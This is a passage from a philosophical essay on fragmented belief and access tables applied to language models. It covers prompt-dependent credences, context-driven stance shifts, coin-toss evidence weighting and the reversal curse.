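Both witnesses are confused, and both could be said to believe that the man had a beard and that he didn't. A detective who knew only this couldn't predict what either would do at the next line-up. An unlabelled pair of credence functions, one assigning high credence to a beard and the other to no beard, wouldn't help him. The table distinguishes the witnesses because it shows which credences each has under which conditions.

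The same is true of language models. Suppose one model states a probability of 30% for kidney disease but bets as though it were 10%, and another states 10% but bets as though it were 30%. A study that reported only the spread of each model's answers would find no difference between them. In use they would differ a great deal, because the first would turn down bets that are good by its stated probability, while the second would accept bets that are bad by its stated probability.

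Saying that there is no belief until someone asks doesn't remove the need for conditions. The view is attractive for a language model, which computes nothing until it receives an input. Elga and Rayo consider it for Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H but knows at once that Beatrice Ogden lives there when he hears her name. If he acquires the belief only then, something about him beforehand must explain why her name prompts it so easily and the apartment number doesn't. If nothing in his state of mind explains this, his memories aren't part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If his memories explain it, we still have to say which of them he can recall in which conditions. A model's weights likewise determine how it would respond to each kind of prompt before anyone types one, and a description of those dispositions has to list them by prompt.

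People can also say one thing and do another without noticing any confusion. To turn right, a cyclist usually begins by steering slightly left. Every competent cyclist does this, yet most will confidently explain that you steer right. Elga and Rayo give the cyclist one row for riding and another, with contrary information, for giving explanations. The invented model's stated probability and its bets differ in much the same way, though we understand less about why.

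### What the agent believes overall

Lewis held that a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. Elga and Rayo reject this standard, and the crossword example shows why. While the solver is stuck, his active row gives a low credence to the claim that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling and, because the row is coherent, a high credence to the negation. By Lewis's standard, adapted to credences, he is confident that "dreamt" is such a word and also confident that it isn't. If we instead require high credence in every row, he isn't confident that it is, although he would write it in an essay without hesitation.

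Bjerring and Tang (2023) say in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that someone who can't recall a word surely has no credence about it either way. A credence function has to contain some number, so the low figure in that row is partly a product of the notation. Entries in an access table therefore don't always represent something the agent thinks.

Elga and Rayo offer a rule of thumb rather than a definition. Under this rule, it is appropriate to attribute an ordinary set of beliefs and desires to an agent if her access table predicts behaviour sufficiently similar to what someone with those beliefs and desires would be disposed to do. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants one, offer a beer to a thirsty guest, and be surprised if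 the fridge is empty. If her table predicts most of this, she has the belief, even if a few rows don't fit it.

The rule of thumb doesn't let us attribute an outright credence to the model that states 30% and bets at 10%, because a credence of 0.30 would predict only its estimates and a credence of 0.10 only its bets. We can still attribute prompt-indexed beliefs to it, namely a credence of 0.30 when asked for a probability and 0.10 when offered a bet. If it behaved as though the probability were 30% under all but some rare type of prompt, we could simply say that its credence was 0.30. "Sufficiently similar" is vague, so in some cases between these two, nobody can say whether the model has an outright credence.

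Schwitzgebel describes a woman who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and sincerely argues for it. Yet in her spontaneous reactions and her judgements of particular people, she behaves as though it were false. When she helps to hire an office manager, the black applicants won't seem the brightest to her, even if they are. Schwitzgebel calls her attitude in-between belief and argues that it is neither belief nor disbelief. A credence near 0.5 wouldn't capture it either, because she doesn't hedge as someone with that credence would.

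In-between belief and access tables are compatible, and Elga and Rayo took much of their argument about the witness from Schwitzgebel. On his view, there may be no yes-or-no answer about what she believes. But both witnesses are in between about the beard, so to predict what either will do, we would also have to list her dispositions. An access table lists them systematically, with credences where needed.

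Seth Yalcin and Hoek instead make belief relative to questions. They treat a question as a division of all possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" groups together the worlds where the word is spelled the same way. "Which English words end in MT?" groups together the worlds with the same list of such words. That "dreamt" ends in MT is a partial answer to both questions, and Hoek counts the two answers as different beliefs. The struggling solver has the first belief but not the second. This explains why his knowledge of spelling didn't help him, whereas the access table only records that it didn't. Hoek objects that Elga and Rayo's conditions needn't have anything to do with what a belief is about.

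On Hoek's account, a choice raises a question if each option has the same value in all the worlds that share an answer to that question. Choosing a wine for a dinner party raises the question of what the main course is, because each bottle's value depends on whether the course is chicken, beef or herring. The value of the bet on the kidney patient depends on whether he is ill, and so does the value of a decision about whether to test him, if the payoffs are the same. The two choices therefore raise the same questions, so Hoek's account implies that the same beliefs should guide both. If a model consistently treats them differently, that is evidence for access tables and against question-relative belief, unless its preferences depend on something other than the payoffs in the prompt.

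Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal share the starting point of Hoek's theory, but in *Idle Questions* they argue that the theory ties belief to action too rigidly and has problems of logical omniscience very similar to those it was meant to solve. They then sketch a more general version.

### A model that tests under one prompt and not under another

Here is a two-row table for the invented model and its 70-year-old patient.

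| Choice condition | Credence in disease | Credence in no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Offered a bet | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Suppose the penalty is 4 points for a missed case, 1 point for a needless test, and 0 otherwise. Compared with doing nothing, ordering the test saves 4 points if the condition is present and loses 1 if it is absent. This is the same gamble as a bet that gains 4 or loses 1, so it has the same break-even probability of 0.20.

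An experimenter poses this decision in two separate conversations. In one, she asks for the probability that the patient is ill and then whether to order the test. In the other, she offers the bet. By the estimate row, the expected loss is 0.7 from testing (0.70 × 1) and 1.2 from not testing (0.30 × 4), so the model should test. By the betting row, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.4, so it should not test.

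The model's average credence, 0.20, doesn't predict its choice under either prompt. At 0.20 both options have an expected loss of 0.8, so the average predicts indifference under both prompts, but the model isn't indifferent under either. The comparison is more informative if the experimenter varies the loss from a missed case.

| Cost of a missed case | Test if the probability is above | Estimate row (0.30) | Betting row (0.10) | Average (0.20) |
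|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Don't test | Don't test | Don't test |
| 3 | 25% | Test | Don't test | Don't test |
| 4 | 20% | Test | Don't test | Indifferent |
| 6 | 14.3% | Test | Don't test | Test |
| 12 | 7.7% | Test | Test | Test |

Any single credence predicts the same decision under both prompts, whatever the penalty for a missed case. The access table predicts different decisions when that penalty is between about 2.3 and 9 points, and the same decision outside that range. An experimenter who used only extreme penalties would therefore see the same decision under both prompts and could wrongly conclude that the model had one credence. Because real models are noisy, the experimenter would compare how often the model tests under each prompt. If the model used one of its two credences at random on each trial, regardless of the prompt, it would test in about half of the trials under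 both prompts when the penalty was 4 points.

Decisions alone don't show that the model's credences differ between the rows. Elga and Rayo's enriched table allows values to vary from row to row, so we could enter a credence of 0.30 in both and suppose that the model gives losses much more weight when it is betting. The model would still be fragmented, but in its values rather than its credence about the patient. We could check this by offering it bets on a fair ten-sided die. If the prompt states that the chance of winning is three in ten and the model still refuses to risk 1 point to gain 4, its attitude to losses probably explains its bets on the patient too. If it takes the die bet but refuses the one on the patient, the difference is more likely to be in its credence.

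### Bjerring and Tang's objection

Bjerring and Tang's case of the two easy steps and the hard one is part of a more general argument. If a fragment of an agent's beliefs contains a proof's premises and its rules of inference, it also contains the conclusion, however long the proof is. The premises are true and the rules hold in every world the fragment leaves open, so the conclusion is true in all of those worlds.

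Elga and Rayo seem to have an answer, because they require an agent to know only how the logical words apply to the sentences she has in mind. Bjerring and Tang reply that people often know more than this. Someone can know that if "It rains" and "If it rains, the match is off" are both true, then "The match is off" is true. She can also know the general rule that whenever "A" and "If A, then B" are true, "B" is true. First-year logic students learn rules in this general form. If a row includes the general rule, the rule covers every sentence of the right form, not just the salient ones, so the row also includes everything the rule yields from what the agent accepts in that row.

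A defender could say that the later sentences in a long proof aren't salient, so the agent isn't yet in a position to apply the rule to them. Bjerring and Tang describe someone who has in mind two sentences, "S₁" and "S₂", and the rule for joining sentences with "and". She infers "S₁ and S₂". From this she can infer "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)", since she already has all its parts in mind, and it is hard to see why she couldn't infer a slightly longer sentence. The defender could instead divide the agent's mind so finely that no row ever contains the premises and the rule together. But then we couldn't count on her to make even the easiest inference, and Elga and Rayo wanted a theory on which ordinary people are logically competent.

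I think the objection succeeds against that ambition, though it doesn't show that the theory is inconsistent. Elga and Rayo construct a table that meets their requirement and still gives Moriarty's contradiction a fair chance of being true. But this table works because Watson knows only about particular sentences, and the theory has no good way to represent his knowledge of a general rule. Schwarz has recently questioned how much of our apparent ignorance needs explaining. He notes that "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" may be a remark about words, and that "credence" is a technical term, so we can't simply observe that people lack certainty in necessary truths. But he also lists miscounted change and bad chess moves among the evidence, and these are harder to attribute to how people talk.

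None of this affects the kidney case. Whether the patient is ill isn't a matter of logic, and the model can have a credence of 0.30 in one row and 0.10 in the other without having missed an inference. If both rows were logically perfect, with every theorem at probability 1, the table would still predict the same tests and refusals. The witnesses and Lewis's map of Princeton are unaffected for the same reason.

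Bjerring and Tang's argument matters if we want to use fragments to explain a model's reasoning errors. Suppose that in a single reply a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and gives rain and thunder together 0.8. No coherent credence function fits that reply. We could say that the condition changed halfway through, but doing so for every such error would produce the extreme fragmentation that Bjerring and Tang describe. The small trading profits available against GPT-OSS-120B raise the same difficulty if all its forecasts belong to one choice condition. We could accept credence functions that are only roughly coherent, or look for another kind of explanation.

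*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine that takes in two logical formulas and computes whether one entails the other. The machine isn't divided into belief states, yet it can complete both of the easy steps and still fail at the hard one because that computation is beyond it. This seems a better description of a language model that goes wrong in a long proof than a separate credence function for every line.

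## When is a prompt evidence, and when does it switch the belief state?

An access table gives the invented kidney model a credence of 0.30 when someone asks for a probability and 0.10 when someone offers a bet. A defender of the single credence function would say that the model may have one credence function and that the prompt is evidence it has just learned. A doctor's credence also changes when she learns the result of a blood test, and nobody concludes from this that she has two belief states.

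### One function for every table

This reply is always available. The single function can cover the prompt as well as the patient, for example by giving each of the two prompts a probability of one half.

| | Asked for a probability | Offered a bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| No disease | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Overall, the function gives disease a probability of 0.20. To condition on the request for a probability, we divide the disease entry in that column by the column's total, which gives 0.15/0.50, or 0.30. The same calculation for the betting column gives 0.05/0.50, or 0.10. One coherent function therefore returns both rows of the table.

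The same construction works for any access table whose conditions exclude one another. If P_c is the credence function for condition c, choose positive weights w_c that sum to 1 and set

P(A and c) = w_c × P_c(A)

for every claim A. Conditioning on c then gives back P_c. Since we can do this for any table at all, the existence of such a function is no evidence that a model has only one belief state.

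The function does have a drawback, which we can see by reading the table across instead of down. If the patient is ill, the probability that the prompt asks for an estimate is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. If he is well, it is 0.35/0.80, or 0.4375. So under this function, a request for an estimate is evidence of kidney disease, by about 1.7 to 1, and an offer of a bet is evidence against it, by 2.25 to 1. Changing the weights on the prompts changes how strong each piece of evidence is, but the odds of disease given the request are always about 3.9 times the odds given the bet. If the request has a weight of 0.9, for example, it favours disease by just 1.1 to 1, but the bet counts against disease by 3.5 to 1.

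If an experimenter chooses the prompt by tossing a coin, the prompt has nothing to do with anyone's kidneys. A single credence function for Lewis's beliefs about Princeton would have to treat boarding a train as strong evidence that Nassau Street runs north-south. It is more natural to say that Lewis used a different map on the train. We already know that someone can write down a single function, so we should ask whether the prompt bears on the claim.

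Sometimes the prompt is evidence about whether disease is present. A bet that offers 9 points against 1 may suggest that whoever set the odds thinks disease unlikely, just as a bookmaker's long odds suggest that a horse is slow. A model that lowers its credence for this reason has updated on evidence. We could check by telling the model that a random number generator chose the payoffs, which should remove the effect. A model that treats the odds as evidence should also behave as though disease were more likely when the possible gain is 2 points than when it is 19.

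### Evidence about the text

A prompt can also be evidence about what kind of text the model is producing. A well-read person asked to fill in the missing number of planets in a 1950s schoolbook will write "nine". The book's date is evidence about its author and doesn't change her own belief that there are eight.

Training a network to predict the next token rewards this sort of completion. Suppose that a model has learned about two kinds of writer, careful clinicians who would put this patient's risk at 30% and brisk gamblers who would put it at 10%. The average figure it produces is

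average answer = P(clinician | prompt) × 30% + P(gambler | prompt) × 10%

If asking for a probability makes it 90% likely that the author is a clinician, the average answer is 28%. If betting language lowers that likelihood to 10%, the average is 12%. This 16-point gap is calculated without using the model's own probability that the patient is ill. A researcher who read these outputs as credences would report two beliefs when only the expected author had changed, unless we count each of these characters as a believer in its own right. Posttraining, which teaches a model to answer as one consistent assistant, should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

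We can separate the two kinds of evidence by looking at what else changes in the model's output. News about the patient's kidneys should change its answers to related questions, such as what a blood test will show, but not its opinions about rent control. Evidence about the writer should change its vocabulary, its tone and its opinions on any topic where different kinds of writers tend to disagree. The separation won't be perfect, because a text that sounds like a specialist's may also contain better information.

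### Two dispositions at once, or a change of mind

Egan distinguishes two ways to challenge the idea that a person has a single belief state. One is to find simultaneous behaviour, or dispositions to behave, that no single credence function explains. The other is to compare behaviour at different times and argue that no plausible series of updates leads from the earlier credences to the later ones. He relies mostly on the first, because everyone agrees that beliefs change and the second argument is more complicated.

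Contemporaneous conflicts are easy to look for in language models. An experimenter can ask for an estimate in one conversation and offer a bet in another. Even if the conversations happen at different times, the weights are the same and no text passes between them, so she could reverse the order or run both at once and expect the same distribution of answers. If the estimate and the bet conflict, the model had both dispositions all along, so a change of mind can't explain the conflict. She does have to make sure that the provider hasn't replaced the model between conversations and that no memory feature copies notes from one to the other.

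Someone disposed to answer a question in a certain way may still be learning something from the question. Lucille couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she said "Yes, of course." A sceptic could say that she took the question as a hint. The sceptic is right if she would also have said yes to "Marta", but if she would have rejected "Marta", a general tendency to follow hints can't explain her answer. The same check works for a model that agrees with whatever name or number the prompt contains.

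Within one conversation, a model's answer may change because the model has updated on new evidence. If a model gives a probability of 30% before reading a laboratory report and 70% after, it may have updated as a sensible doctor would. To find fragmentation here, we need a later answer that no plausible update on the intervening text could produce. A fall from 30% to 10% after a paragraph about a town library might be an example.

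### Four ways to tell an update from a switch

| What the experimenter does | If the model updates on evidence | If the prompt switches its belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question without adding information | The answer stays the same | The answer may change |
| Presents the same facts in a different order | The answer stays the same, if the order carries no information | The answer may depend on what came last |
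| Removes the supposed evidence and keeps the setting | The answer goes back | The answer may stay where it was |
| Adds the same new evidence under both prompts | Both answers respond to it in the same way | One may respond more than the other, or alone |

Suppose a positive test is five times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by five, raising a credence of 0.30 to 0.68 and a credence of 0.10 to 0.36. If the model now states 68% but still bets as though the probability were 10%, the result has changed its estimates but not its bets. Egan expects divided believers to show this pattern. If all of a person's belief states took in everything she learned, they would grow more alike, and it would be hard to see how she became fragmented about something she had learned. He therefore wants an account of fragmented belief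 to specify which evidence each belief state responds to.

Deleting a whole conversation doesn't show whether a model had updated or switched, because a model with fixed weights will go back to its original answers either way. A more useful test is to delete or retract the evidence and leave everything else in place. People don't always pass this test either. Egan observes that someone may give up a discredited claim but keep the conclusions she drew from it.

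A changed answer in any of these tests could still be a response to evidence about the text, because even slightly different wording can suggest a different writer.

### Debates and long books

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context window, then asked again. They define a shift as an answer that differs between having no context and having the accumulated text. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would fulfil and the other would refuse. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political books or speeches, then took sides on 51 policy questions. In the research task, models searched the web for material about the same works and summarised it.

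| Model | Answers changed after debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

All these changes happened within a conversation, so they may be changes of mind. A model that reconsiders in a debate may be responding to its opponent's reasons. However, in a separate task where one model tried to persuade another using a single technique, the choice of technique made little difference. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when its opponent relied on facts, and 64.4% when its opponent cited respected people who shared the view. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was between 22.8% and 24.4% for all five techniques. Many of the questions were moral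 ones, on which an appeal to values or empathy can be a good reason, whereas on questions of fact we would expect facts to count for much more than respected supporters. Support for a policy is also a stance and not a credence, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether a model has one credence function.

The reading task is easier to interpret because some of the books don't address many of the survey's questions. Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, for example, was published in 1953, and the survey asks about banning TikTok and insurance cover for IVF. Yet after reading Kirk, GPT-5 changed 21.5% of its answers and Grok 4 changed 47.1%. The book could well have served as evidence about the text, since a long stretch of conservative prose makes a conservative sentence more likely to come next. It could also have changed the models' beliefs, if they accepted Kirk's general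 outlook and applied it to new cases. Particular arguments seem to matter as well. GPT-5 changed 31.4% of its answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a handbook of current policy proposals, but only 2.0% after Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790).

Geng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by removing part of the context. For each of ten policy topics, they found the sentences in the reading that were closest to it in meaning, then either masked those sentences or gave the model only those sentences to read. After reading complete conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers on these topics, and it still changed 90.0% when they masked the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts drives the shifts, rather than specific information about the topics.

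That conclusion seems too strong. An 80,000-word book has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 of them leaves about 95% of the text, including many passages that bear on the topic less directly. Grok 4 also changed 90.0% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so the relevant sentences were enough to produce the shift even though they weren't necessary for it.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with politically neutral text of the same length, so we can't tell how much a long text on any subject would have changed the answers. The research task partly serves as that comparison. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, which suggests that chance explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. For Grok 4, which changed 10.8% after research, chance could explain more. Geng and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how long the shifts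 last and whether later interactions can undo them.

One result from Geng and colleagues looks like uneven updating. When they varied the length of the persuasion task, the views that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 stated shifted early, while their choice of actions kept shifting in later rounds. We would expect the two to shift together if a single belief state guided both. But they used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which side an action favoured, and some of the difference may come from this method.

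### Sixty-four tosses, listed or counted

It is hard to say how far reading Kirk should change someone's view of rent control, but the effect of evidence about a coin can be calculated exactly. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models that a coin had a fixed but unknown probability of heads. They then gave the models evidence in several forms, including a record of every toss in order and a summary of only the numbers of heads and tails. If an observer starts out treating all values of the coin's probability of heads as equally likely, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the record and the summary are the same evidence.

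They should also leave the observer equally open to new evidence. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a probability of 0.50, but another head raises the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues call the number of new observations that a belief is worth its weight. To measure it, they add *m* new tosses and estimate two slopes: *a*, how much the later answer depends on the old proportion of heads, and *S*, how much it depends on the new proportion. The weight is

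w = m × a/S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes are 64/82 and 16/82, so the weight is 64.

Their most direct test, which needs no regression, used cases where a model's estimates after a record of 64 tosses and after a summary of 64 were within two percentage points of each other. They then added the same 16 tosses to both, with either 25% or 75% heads. The table shows how far apart the model's estimates were after these two sets of new tosses.

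| | After a record | After a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 10 points | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 4 |

In five of the six models, states that gave the same answer responded differently to the same new evidence. No single function that conditions only on the tosses can do that. A function that also conditions on the format could, but under it, how well a coin's past predicts its future would depend on whether someone listed the tosses or counted them. Llama-3.1-8B is a weaker example than the table suggests. By the regression measure, its record and summary had almost equal weights, 21 and 22 observations. Its estimates responded less to all tosses, old or new, when the earlier ones came as a record.

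Rewording the question also changed the answers. An ideal observer's estimate would be about 48 points higher after a record of 64 tosses with 75% heads than after one with 25%. In Qwen3-32B, the difference was about 51 points when the prompt asked for the "best estimate of the number of H in the next 100 tosses", but about 12 points when it began "If this coin is tossed 100 more times". Neither wording contains any information about the coin. Rewording mattered much less when a source had stated the probability. The answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B then stayed close to the stated figure under all four wordings.

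The sharpest conflict was between answering a question and continuing a text. Li and colleagues either asked for an estimate or ended the prompt with "Next outcome:" and read off the probabilities of H and T. They scored each response on a scale where 0 meant ignoring the evidence and 1 meant following it fully. In Llama-3.1-8B, given a record of 64 tosses, the continuation scored 0.74 and the estimate 0.02. Given a probability stated by a source, the continuation scored 0.01 and the estimate 0.99. The model had both dispositions at once, so the difference wasn't a change of mind. It may not be a conflict of beliefs either, since the continuation could reflect what usually follows a string of Hs and Ts rather than an opinion about the coin. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate scored 0.97 for the record, and the continuation also followed a stated probability.

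Their test of order gives a less clear result. They described 100 flips in prose, with a different proportion of heads in each half, and the three smallest models' continuations depended much more on the last 50 flips than on the first 50. But the prompt didn't say that the coin's probability was fixed, so it was reasonable to suspect that the coin had changed and rely on the recent flips. The layout of the new tosses is a better test, because the models had been told that the probability was fixed. When 16 new tosses had their own line, Qwen3-8B's continuation responded to them with a slope of 0.71. When the same tosses came at the end of the existing line, the slope was 0.08. A line break is not evidence about the coin, so the ideal slope is the same in both cases, about 0.20.

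Changing the question could even affect how firmly a model held to a probability it had been given. If a source reports the probability, the report is evidence that contrary tosses should eventually outweigh. An instruction to treat the probability as exactly some number, regardless of any observations, is a rule for answering, so the answer should stay the same however many tosses follow. When the prompt asked about the next 100 tosses, all six models kept to the instructed probability, and five moved away from the reported one. When it asked about the next toss, four models moved away from the instructed probability too, and the report's weight in Qwen3-8B fell from the equivalent of 288 observations to 10.

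Li and colleagues included a neutral-text control, which the reading experiment lacked. They altered the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models so that the models continued as if they had seen a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, but a passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. So the content of the tosses mattered, not just the amount of text they put between the change and the answer.

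After Llama-3.1-8B had read a record of 64 tosses, they also blocked all text after the record from using the first 48. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones, so it could have carried forward a conclusion drawn from all 64. But the weight of the record fell from about 14 observations to 4. Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of their evidence and compute each answer afresh from whatever text is accessible. If so, even a change of mind within a conversation is less like a person's than it appears, because it lasts only while the text that caused it remains accessible.

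This proposal also gives us less reason to say that the prompt selects one of two stored belief states. A model may extract different information from a list than from a pair of totals because counting is hard. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to count the heads in a record of 64 tosses, it was right only 5% of the time. An access table can have one row for lists and another for totals, but the difference between the rows might come from poor counting.

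Reasoning before answering removed most of the difference. In the three models that Li and colleagues tested this way, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 observations in either form, compared with 16 to 107 when the models answered directly. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and calculated from the total. They relied on the written count even when it was wrong. Qwen3.8-27B used its miscount in 179 of the 183 cases where doing so would change the answer.

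Of three commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 64 with its reasoning mode switched off. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave the record 67 to 72 and the summary only 39 to 49. Larger models can therefore also be sensitive to the form of evidence, but this sensitivity is much weaker in some current models and may disappear when a model writes out its evidence. A fair test of the kidney case would let the model reason both before it bets and before it gives a probability, and would tell it that the payoffs were random.

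## How far do models' answers change with question direction, language and wording?

In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, the prompt contained all the evidence the models needed. Most questions people ask a chatbot depend instead on what the model learned in training, and the form of the question can affect whether the model gives that information at all.

A single credence function has trouble accounting for cases like that of Egan's Lucille, who could use what she knew about Gretl for one question but not for another. It can more easily account for conflicting answers, which resemble Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Princeton, since these may only mean that one belief state is disordered or that the model reports it badly.

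### Facts that a model recalls in one direction

The best-known case of missing information is the "reversal curse", which Berglund, Tong and colleagues named in 2023. A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. They further trained two older models, GPT-3 and Llama-1, on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models failed, giving the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models failed too. Paraphrasing each fact several times, presenting the facts as questions and answers, and including other facts in both orders didn't help.

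Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. They suspect that training text seldom mentions the parent before the celebrity. GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so its difficulty was with what it had retained from training rather than with the logic. These results are for 2023 models. Several groups have since reduced the effect by training models on reversed text, and a current system might do much better.

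Elga and Rayo's Jack has the same difficulty. He can complete "The person in apartment ___ is named Beatrice Ogden", but not "The person in apartment 23-H is named ___". Whether we say that he believes she lives there or that he doesn't, we wrongly predict how he will do on one of the two sentences. Elga and Rayo therefore give him one row for when he hears a name, which includes the information about 23-H, and another for when he hears an apartment number, which includes nothing relevant. We could write two similar rows for GPT-4's information about Tom Cruise's mother.

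When Jack is faced with the apartment number, he groans and mutters that he knows this. Elga and Rayo make a related point about the word "dreamt". Someone who hasn't yet heard the puzzle might think "I knew that already" when told that the word ends in MT, and Elga and Rayo take this as a sign that she had the information all along. The retrained models gave no such sign when asked about *Abyssal Melodies*, because Hawthorne's name was no more likely than anyone else's. Perhaps they had the information but the question didn't retrieve it, or perhaps training never stored it in a form that such a question could retrieve.

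### Out of reach, or never stored?

A recognition question, which supplies the name and asks whether it is right, can help here. The experimenter would ask "Is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* Uriah Hawthorne?" and then ask the same question with another invented name from the training set, in case the model agrees with any name it sees. We would expect these results:

| What training left behind | "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" | "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" | "Is the composer Uriah Hawthorne?" |
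|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this fact | Wrong | Wrong | Same answer for any name |
| A link from the name to the work | Right | Wrong | Yes, and no for other names |
| Links in both directions | Right | Right | Yes, and no for other names |

A model in the middle row would resemble Lucille and Jack. But because the recognition question contains Hawthorne's name, the model could answer "yes" by going from the name to the work, as in training, and checking that the two match. Its "yes" therefore wouldn't show that it had stored the fact in a form that doesn't depend on direction and had merely failed to retrieve it when asked the open question.

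One reply to Berglund and colleagues' online summary compares the mechanism to a lookup table that maps input A to output B but has no entry from B to A. Elga and Rayo's telephone book has the same limitation, but someone with only a number could find its owner by reading through hundreds of pages. A model that reasons before it answers might search similarly, by listing well-known actors and recalling each one's mother until it reaches Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Whether the information counts as out of reach then depends partly on how long we let the model search.

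An access table doesn't show what was stored. Elga and Rayo say that a person can have access to information she hasn't represented in advance, as long as she can produce it quickly when she needs it. They borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book soon and doesn't care whether the shop had it in the warehouse or printed it to order. Researchers have to look at the network itself to find out what it stored during training.

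Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small networks of the kind used in language models on invented facts about pairs of entities. The training data gave some facts in both directions, so that the networks could learn to reverse them, and others in only one direction. The networks were then tested on the missing direction. When each entity had its own internal code instead of a name, the networks did well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that gives 1 when the right answer is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. When the entities had two-part names written as ordinary text, accuracy was 0.0%, whatever the depth of the network.

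Wang and Sun connect this failure to the binding problem, a long-standing question about how a brain or a network combines scattered information into one whole. They propose two causes:

- A network forms one representation of Tom Smith when it reads his name and another when it is about to produce his name, and nothing ties the two together.
- Learning about one person also alters what the network has stored about people with similar names.

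Their experiments support both. Networks designed to predict the entity itself, rather than the words of its name, could reverse facts. Their performance got worse as more entities shared a first or last name, falling almost to zero in the deeper networks when 20 entities shared each one. At least for small networks and synthetic facts, this suggests that the usual training never stores the reverse direction in a usable form.

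Wang and Sun call the resulting knowledge "fragmented", referring to how the network stores it. They object to training on reversed text as a fix because the network still doesn't store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. Suppose a developer uses this fix anyway, and the model now answers correctly in both directions. Someone who identifies fragments by how a mind stores information would say that the model's knowledge of Tom Smith is still divided. An interpretationist would disagree, since explaining the model's behaviour no longer requires two belief states.

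### What the reversal curse rules out

The reversal curse is a serious problem for the view that a model has one coherent belief but reports it unevenly. If a model has a high credence that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then asking it who the composer was should make his name at least slightly more likely than a random one, and it doesn't. A defender could say that this type of question makes the belief completely inaccessible, but she would then be making access depend on the question, as Elga and Rayo do.

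A single incoherent credence function can better explain the effect of question direction if it assigns credences to sentences. It could assign 0.9 to "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and almost nothing to "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", even though the two are true in the same circumstances. The recognition question tests this explanation. If a model agreed that the composer was Hawthorne and rejected other names, but still couldn't say who the composer was, a low credence in the second sentence would explain why it couldn't name him but not why it agreed.

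The failure doesn't suggest several believers, at least if the believers are instances, because each instance is disposed from the start of a conversation to answer in one direction and fail in the other. A sceptic who thinks that there is no believer can also accept the result, since a lookup table with a missing entry could fail in the same way without having beliefs. Hoek can accept it too, because on his view "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" are different questions, and a person can have the answer to one without the other.

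Language could be a choice condition in the same way as direction. Berglund and colleagues mention that Roger Grosse and colleagues, using an entirely different method, also found the reversal curse in translation. Suppose a model can name the mayor of a small Catalan town when asked in Catalan but not in English. To check that it understands both questions, we could state the fact in Catalan in the prompt and ask about it in English. If it then answers correctly, it had earlier failed to recall the fact. We could also offer the mayor's name in English, along with some wrong names, and see which it accepts.

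If a model named one mayor in Catalan and a different one in English, its beliefs might be divided. But the English-language sources could also be out of date, and the model might be continuing each text as a source in that language would. Before drawing a conclusion, we would have to tell the model the date and ask for the current mayor in both languages.

### How a coherent belief can produce incoherent answers

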